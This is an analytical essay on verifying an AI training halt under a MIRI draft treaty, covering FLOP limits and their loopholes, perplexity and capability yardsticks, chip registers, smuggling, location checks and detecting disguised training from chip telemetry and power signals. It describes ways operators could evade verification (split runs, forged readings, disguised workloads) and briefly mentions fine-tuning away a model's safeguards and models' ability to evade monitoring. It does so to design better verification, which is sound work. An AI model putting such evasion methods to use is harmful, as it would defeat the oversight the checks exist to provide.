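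A model for self-driving cars could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and still be legal. Like the If Anyone Builds It draft, the MIRI draft allows exceptions for such specialised systems. The technical body would grant them, subject to a veto by either government. To judge an application, inspectors would need to know the training data as well as the FLOP count, because a model that learns only from road video and steering records is unlikely to become good at writing software, but one that also learns from a large body of text and code might. They would have to examine the data and then verify that the developer used nothing else.

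Openly released models are harder to control because anyone may already have a copy. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them could be downloaded. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could stop people from substantially changing these models but not from running them, which is why the limit for post-training is a tenth of the limit for a new model.

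Most ordinary fine-tuning would be far below that limit. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters on a million discharge letters of 500 tokens each. By the training formula, this takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount that needs approval. However, somebody could use a small fine-tuning run to remove a model's safeguards. The FLOP limits would not prevent this, because they are meant to stop people from building more capable models, not from misusing existing ones.

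Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because much of it is inference. A developer might have a model write ten answers to each maths problem, then train it on only the best one. If the answers are equally long, the model generates ten tokens for every token the developer keeps. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it once takes six, so each kept token requires 26 operations per parameter, of which 20, or 77%, are inference. If the developer trained on every answer, inference would be a quarter of the total. Inference usually takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of the FLOP, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's capacity idle.

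The MIRI draft classes reinforcement learning as training, but its definition leaves unclear whether the FLOP used to generate the model's answers count towards the limit. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the post-training limit would allow about 450 billion tokens of training if only the parameter updates counted, but about 104 billion if generating the answers counted too and the developer kept one in ten.

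Counting everything is the safer rule, but it would be hard to enforce. An operator could generate the answers in another data centre, where they would look like ordinary chatbot traffic, and send only the best ones to the training cluster. Inspectors might catch this by asking where the training data came from, since the approved-methods list covers data generation, but they would not get to ask if the training run was too small to need approval.

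A developer could also split one forbidden run into a little over a hundred pieces, each just under 10²² FLOP and each starting from the parameters saved by the one before. Nothing in the draft's definition of a training run or in Article IV requires adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could reasonably argue that the whole series is one process, but a treaty shouldn't depend on their winning that argument. A limit on the total training that has gone into a set of parameters would be better. Inspectors would then need to see each model's history, because any training done before a run would count toward the limit. Splitting the work between many small sites is a separate problem, which the draft tries to prevent by requiring states to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

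### What the FLOP count misses

A model's ability depends less closely on the computing used to train it than many people assumed. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

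McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

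In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the Claude figures include post-training and called them "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing. They are much worse news for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than for the MIRI limit, which is a hundred times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the higher threshold but use fifty times the MIRI limit. But Anthropic also said that many of its models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without saying how much less. And the MIRI limit would have to come down as algorithms improved.

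### Measuring the model instead

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure would reflect better algorithms as well as more computing.

To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of four, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. The proposal uses the loss at the end of pre-training.

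overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's newer models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested perplexity as the measure. Under Pachocki's version, companies would promise not to exceed a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would create a series of temporary, self-imposed stops.

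Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

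Kaplan supported the first objection with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of performance on many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pre-training | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four, but o3 scores 12 points more. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores came from tests with different settings, and that the two companies measure loss on different data. The difference in data matters less here because the table compares OpenAI's models only with one another.

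*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster in 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital, but progress on measures of ability has not sped up as much.

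Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing one, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite and the model would look incapable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. To catch it, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether it had hidden abilities. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company had a legitimate reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

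Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms under the limit, and could then catch up very quickly if it was lifted or somebody broke it. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. A FLOP limit has the same weakness, and the MIRI draft deals with it in a similar way.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures: a model's overall abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to what people fear, but they also require far more judgement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) calls for more attention to the second and third measures. Lorica has also written before about the pitfalls of designing such tests.

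### What an outsider could check, and when

Inspectors from a rival government would not be able to check all of these measures equally early, or with equal confidence.

| Yardstick | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Compare the declared plan with the limit | Count from a trustworthy record of the chips' work | Estimate from the parameters and tokens, if the developer reports them truthfully |
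| Perplexity | Forecast only | Test saved copies on unseen text | Test the model as it was before post-training |
| Capability | No reliable forecast | Test saved copies for known dangers | Test again after each round of post-training |

With computing, unlike the other measures, an inspector can sometimes rule out a violation by counting the chips, without seeing the model or its data. Five hundred H100s running at full speed for a week can't perform more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so they can't complete a forbidden pre-training run in that time. But the same cluster could exceed the post-training limit in little more than a day, so to rule that out, the inspector would have to know what the chips were doing.

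To check perplexity, the inspector needs access to the model and a collection of test text that the developer has never seen. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could prepare a shared collection fairly easily. Each company now measures loss with its own data and software, so an outsider can compare the slopes of the published curves but not the loss values.

Capability tests need even closer access, and their results can be hard to share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the group extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.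 A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory, or an American inspector at a Chinese one, would probably meet more resistance, and the two governments could interpret the same test result differently.

FLOP is therefore the most practical basis for a ban between governments that don't trust each other, because they can check it before a model exists. Capability tests are better for finding out whether the limit is in the right place. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the technical body can test models trained in the middle band and lower the limits if those models are more capable than expected.

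## Finding, counting and tracking the chips

Counting chips can rule out a forbidden training run only if the inspector has counted all of them. When a government hands over a list of its AI chips, its rivals need to know whether the list is correct, meaning every listed chip is in its stated location, and complete, meaning no chips are left out.

Suppose a country declares 40,000 chips at one site. Inspectors can go there and count them, so they would probably soon discover a false declaration. But if the country has another 5,000 chips in a building it never declared, visits to the declared site won't reveal them, and the inspectors don't know where else to look.

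### Which chips go on the list

The MIRI draft treaty sets a minimum size because registering every gaming computer would not be sensible. It defines a covered cluster as a group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. For example, three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building.

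The number comes from the limits on training. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

| Limit in the draft | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where training needs approval | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, where post-training becomes illegal | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where training a new model becomes illegal | 2 years |

Somebody with an unregistered group of chips this size could therefore skip the approval process, but would need a very long time to train a forbidden new model. Scher and colleagues consider that risk acceptable. The post-training limit is much less well protected, because somebody could use the same chips to exceed it in less than three months without ever registering them.

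A lower minimum would close that gap but cover many more owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals have that many. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might later reduce the minimum to eight. For smaller numbers of chips, governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to watch sales and notice anyone assembling a cluster.

Better algorithms would also make the minimum outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To catch the same models, the verifier would have to lower the minimum from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

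### Keeping the list correct

Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government would update it at least every 90 days.

Most large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, once they had monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move into a larger facility, but their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Fewer sites would make inspection practical and make the chips easier to shut down or destroy if a government attempted a breakout.

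To check an entry, inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI points out that this requires physical access but no new technology, so it could begin almost immediately.

The register would soon become inaccurate if nobody tracked the chips as they moved and broke. Owners would therefore have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move, which inspectors could watch. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips wrote off 3% of them each year. Without certification, the owner could remove 3,000 chips a year from the register without proving they had been destroyed, enough for more than 180 groups of 16.

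But the draft's deadlines conflict. The treaty text requires governments to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, while the appendix on finding chips allows about two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Under the treaty text, a government still searching in good faith on day 121 would be in violation, and its rivals would have trouble telling it from one that was hiding chips.

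### From the factory to the data centre

A one-time search would miss chips made afterwards. The verifier would have to track each new chip from the factory to its installation at a declared site. This would be much easier because very few companies can do the most difficult steps in making an AI chip. The shares below are for 2025.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Mostly NVIDIA |
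| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan, about 90% |
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, all of them |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

According to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three TSMC plants could run the process that made most AI chips. These plants also make phone chips, but inspectors can tell the two apart because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

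MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras in the factories and count components at several stages of production. If 10,000 processors went in for packaging and 9,700 finished chips came out, the inspectors would ask to see the 300 rejects. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way.

A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both the United States and China. The rule for machines would be stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

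China is building its own version of this supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips. MIRI calls China's progress slow, and argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the agreement, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art chips. That wouldn't settle American doubts about China itself, because chips that Chinese companies design and make at home won't appear in the records of NVIDIA or TSMC. American inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories, and China would presumably demand the same access to plants that supply American companies.

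A supplier can also be mistaken about who its customers are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. TSMC apparently did not know who was getting the chips, even though it knew how many it had made.

### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, are the closest thing to a real trial of chip tracking. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together they have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. A 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gave a range of 100,000 to one million H100s.

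The range is wide because investigators have detected only some of the smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered more than ten schemes. The chips in those schemes are a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. If the known schemes accounted for 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling was still hidden and a million if 90% was.

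A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. The chips still leave traces. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi had no right to question sellers or enter buildings. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

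Under a halt that included China, smuggled chips would not necessarily be hidden. Chinese companies presumably run many of them in ordinary data centres, and the government could register them like any others. It would have good reason to, because a declared cluster could keep running legally. But if the Americans didn't know how many chips had reached China, they couldn't tell whether the Chinese register was complete.

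### Timing a chip's reply

Governments could also check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore. If it were really in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach it and return over fibre. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

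The server must also know which chip has replied. Current methods use a secret key stored on the chip, like the one on a bank card. MIRI warns that these keys were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker, who might extract one and use it to fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

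Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared timing with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They concluded that only timing and physical inspections were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable enough. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar recommends the same sequence and notes that verifiers have little information about chips in shipping or storage. Chips that are switched off also can't reply to timing checks.

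NVIDIA has begun to use this approach. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the software verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that it uses server data and reply times, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would start.

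A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called such checks "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do them, but NVIDIA did not confirm his account (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

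In November, Congress was still considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement, and lets it choose inspections, company declarations or timing checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". Owners who knew when inspectors were coming could prepare.

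Even if the law passes and the software works as intended, a halt would need more precise checks. Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, which is what export controls mostly need, but not to tell a declared data centre from an undeclared one across town. The verifier could use timing to detect that chips had left the area or stopped replying, but inspectors would still have to count them on site.

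Each side would also have to trust the servers and the software. In 2025, Beijing summoned NVIDIA's representatives over American plans to track chips and other alleged security risks, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. China is unlikely to accept a system that an American company runs for the American government. A shared system would need code that both sides had examined and servers that neither controlled alone.

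### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these checks would find a cluster that its owner had left off the register and disconnected from the tracking system. The verifier has to search for such clusters, and smaller ones are harder to find. The table also shows how much power the chips would need, at about 700 watts per H100, excluding cooling and other equipment.

| H100s in one place | Power for the chips | How hard to find, in the drafters' view | Target for registering them |
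|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Challenging | Year 2 |

These are judgements by Scher and colleagues, who cite no exercise in which analysts searched for clusters of known size and counted how many they missed. They are also more confident in their timetable than in their estimates, since they give governments ten days to register clusters of 1,000 chips without establishing that anyone can find them reliably.

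Satellites are best at detecting the largest sites. A building with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint and its own electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which thermal cameras can detect. If a site used an unusual amount of power, inspectors could visit to see what was using it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none had become a data centre.

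A site with 1,000 chips needs 700 kilowatts, as do many factories and large offices, so its power use isn't a helpful clue. Satellite images are only somewhat useful for finding a site that size. As newer chips do more work per watt, sites with the same computing capacity will become harder to notice, which is partly why the draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

Purchase records would cover chips in buildings of any size. Investigators would collect several years of sales data from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors, then compare it with the register. Suppose the records showed that a country had bought two million chips, while its register listed 1.9 million and inspectors had certified the destruction or export of another 50,000. That would leave 50,000 unaccounted for. Investigators would then know how many chips to look for, which they can't learn from satellites,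 though they still wouldn't know where the chips were. Scher and colleagues think that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels.

People who worked on a hidden site could reveal its location. The draft would void any contract that stopped them from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. It doesn't require governments to pay them, because other countries might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them. In May 2026, however, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a programme under US export controls that rewards people who report chip smuggling, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

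Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Suppose each person who knew about a project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A report would be almost certain if 10,000 people knew, but only about 10% likely if 100 did. The real chance per person is unknown, and it might be much lower in a country that punishes whistleblowers' families, whatever protection the treaty promised.

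A tip or a satellite image might be enough for a government to request a challenge inspection. If both the United States and China approved, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. An undeclared cluster is easier for inspectors to find than a forbidden training run, because an operator can stop a program in seconds, but racks, cooling equipment and heavy power cables are hard to remove in a day, especially when officials are searching vehicles.

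Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That might be enough to check a few suspected large sites, but not to search for hundreds of small ones. Both governments would have to approve an increase.

Inspectors would have no right of entry in countries outside the agreement. The coalition would depend instead on satellites, spies and trade records, and on limiting how many chips reached those countries.

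Some chips would escape the search. One member of the team at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, but adds that nobody knows the real number. It should fall as chips wear out, although the team has found no good estimate of how long that takes.

MIRI's writer thinks the number of missing chips would probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but recent progress makes that harder to accept. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half its peak speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. According to IT之家, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that. Even the bottom of the range could be enough to train a model near the frontier, if the owner also had the algorithms, data and staff. It would help a great deal if the missing chips were scattered, because a single cluster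 of 10,000 is about the size that intelligence agencies can probably find.

### Training across many small sites

The chips might not need to be in one place. Developers normally train large models on chips that exchange data constantly over very fast cables. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train the model on a different part of the data and share their results over slower connections.

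The original draft already outlawed this for any network with more capacity than 16 H100s in total, but it did little to help inspectors enforce the ban, because each group could look like a small, legal cluster on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a loophole and proposes that a group also count as a covered cluster if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so the original rule would let a small site hold more of them than the memory limit would.

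MIRI's researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales. In the simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. MIRI concludes that such a project would need tens of thousands of sites and would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

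The figures are extrapolations because nobody has tried distributed training at that scale. Better methods could reduce the cost, so the draft restricts research on them.

Satellites and power meters would be little help in finding sites this small, so the verifier would have to look for missing chips and for people willing to report a site. If each site had 16 H100s, 10,000 sites would need 160,000 chips, worth about $5 billion at 2025 prices. Comparing sales records with the register should reveal that many missing chips, provided the register is otherwise accurate. Technicians would also have to visit every site to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it.

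MIRI also suggests random inspections, but these would not achieve much under the limit of 20 a year. If a country had a million buildings that could house a small cluster, and 10,000 of them did, 20 random visits would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one cluster. A visit based on a tip would have much better odds, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

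The verifier would have a good chance of catching a secret attempt to match the frontier with many small groups of chips, but could easily miss one that only just broke the rules. One group of 16 H100s needs two years to reach the limit for a new model, so 25 groups could reach it in about a month, though slow connections would make the real time longer. Those groups would have only 400 chips in total, few enough to be lost among ordinary errors in the sales records, and a handful of people could look after them. The resulting model would be well behind today's best unless its developers also had much better algorithms.

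## Telling training from other work by its physical signals

Once inspectors have found and counted the chips, they still have to learn what each one is doing. They can't rely on the operator's account alone, because the operator is under suspicion. The chips also provide independent evidence, because they draw current, heat up and exchange data in patterns that vary with the job.

A building's total power draw is weak evidence of AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and warns that a load of this size doesn't identify a building as an AI site. A thermal camera has the same limitation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that power alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

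When Ansari reviewed the field in April, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. A false alarm is permitted work that a monitor flags as forbidden. An earlier workload classifier, a program that uses measured signals to label a job as training, inference or other work, had recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had tested it systematically against operators who disguised their work. Several experiments published since June, most of them on how the signals change from moment to moment, fill part of this gap.

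### What a training step leaves behind

A developer trains a model by repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the training program traces the errors to individual parameters (the backward pass) and then updates the parameters. Inference consists only of forward passes.

The forward and backward passes of training are mostly multiplication, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The parameter update needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch parameters from memory and write them back, so the current it draws usually drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update distinguishes training from other work more than any other feature.

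When many chips train one model, they have to exchange results before each new step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements showing that power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The whole cycle takes roughly a second, so a large training run makes the building's power use rise and fall at regular intervals. Running a chatbot doesn't produce this pattern, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

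During inference, a chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves moving data to and from memory. The first stage therefore resembles training more closely than the second does, and some detectors confuse it with training.

Energy use is another clue, because training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model over it, and so about three times as much energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no operator can avoid this ratio. That is true, but training on a million words could use as much energy as inference on three million, so inspectors can use the ratio directly only if they know how much text the chip processed.

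A detector also has to follow the signals over time, because a snapshot isn't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that were not training, and 101 of them had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

### The chip's own instruments

Every recent NVIDIA chip reports its power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and several other readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip or give access to the model or its data. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. The jobs took about 117 chip-hours and consisted of 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

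They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each of the 400 trees applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, such as whether memory use rose quickly in the first 30 seconds. The classifier was right on 98.2% of the runs left out of the fitting. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chip models. Rahman and Tajdari left each of the nine models out of the fitting in turn and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% every time. Inspectors could therefore use such a classifier on a new NVIDIA chip before collecting many examples from it.

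Results against disguised training varied much more.

| Disguise | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Already among the classifier's examples | 100% |
| New to the classifier, made without access to its workings | 95.2% on average, 59% at worst |
| New to the classifier, spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |
| New to the classifier, made by someone who had studied an earlier version | 43% to 87% |

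For a halt, the worst results matter more than the average, because an operator who had tried several disguises would use the one that worked best.

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises for training and then refitted the classifier with examples of them. New disguises often worked at first. In the last round, one got 94% of its training past the existing classifier, but the refitted classifier caught all of it. Inspectors in a foreign data centre wouldn't receive labelled examples of the operator's latest disguise, so they couldn't count on doing as well as the refitted classifier.

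Training on several chips was harder to hide than training on one. This helps inspectors, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. But the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. That may be a reasonable assumption when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machines, but in an inspection the operator being inspected controls them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that someone with control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. The operator could replay yesterday's readings from a chatbot while the chip trained a model. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the false readings would match ordinary inference. Built-in readings are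 therefore useful against an operator only if tamper-resistant hardware protects them from the sensor to the inspector.

Monfared and colleagues tried to detect whether a chip is in use without relying on trusted readings. In their method, the inspector sends the chip a computing puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if another job is using the chip. A related test checks whether data is really in the chip's own fast memory. These tests can suggest that a chip is busy, but not what it is working on, and the puzzles use power and computing time. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of use, not proof.

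### A probe on the power cable

Inspectors could also bring their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a chip closely related to the H100. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so its readings don't pass through the operator's software.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings per second, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in every 256, so a slower, cheaper instrument might be enough.

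Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 examples of training under four disguises. They refitted the classifier with three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four left-out disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other.

They raised that result to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the brief drop in current during the parameter update. But they wrote the rule after studying the disguise, and they set its sensitivity so that it raised no extra false alarms on the recordings they already had. Inspectors facing a new disguise would have neither advantage, so they may not get the same improvement.

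The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A forbidden run that would otherwise take 1,000 H100s twelve days would then take roughly 17 to 39 days, giving inspectors and whistleblowers longer to notice it.

### Comparing the signals with the declaration

Inspectors can use a classifier to search for signs of training. They could instead use a signature check, which means recording the work the operator has declared and investigating whenever measured signals differ from those recordings. A bank does something similar when it questions an unusual payment without knowing every method of fraud.

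*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on one H200 with an external current probe. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson cut 23.4 hours of recordings into five-second windows and described the pattern of the current in each with 25 numbers. A program scored each window by how much it differed from recordings of the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window using separate recordings of declared work, and used no examples of training to build the check.

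The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over recordings from a separate day, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. Those recordings included 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

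For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier on the same chip, and it also caught all 188 episodes. The two methods differ more in what inspectors need beforehand and what they can learn from an alarm.

| | Workload classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
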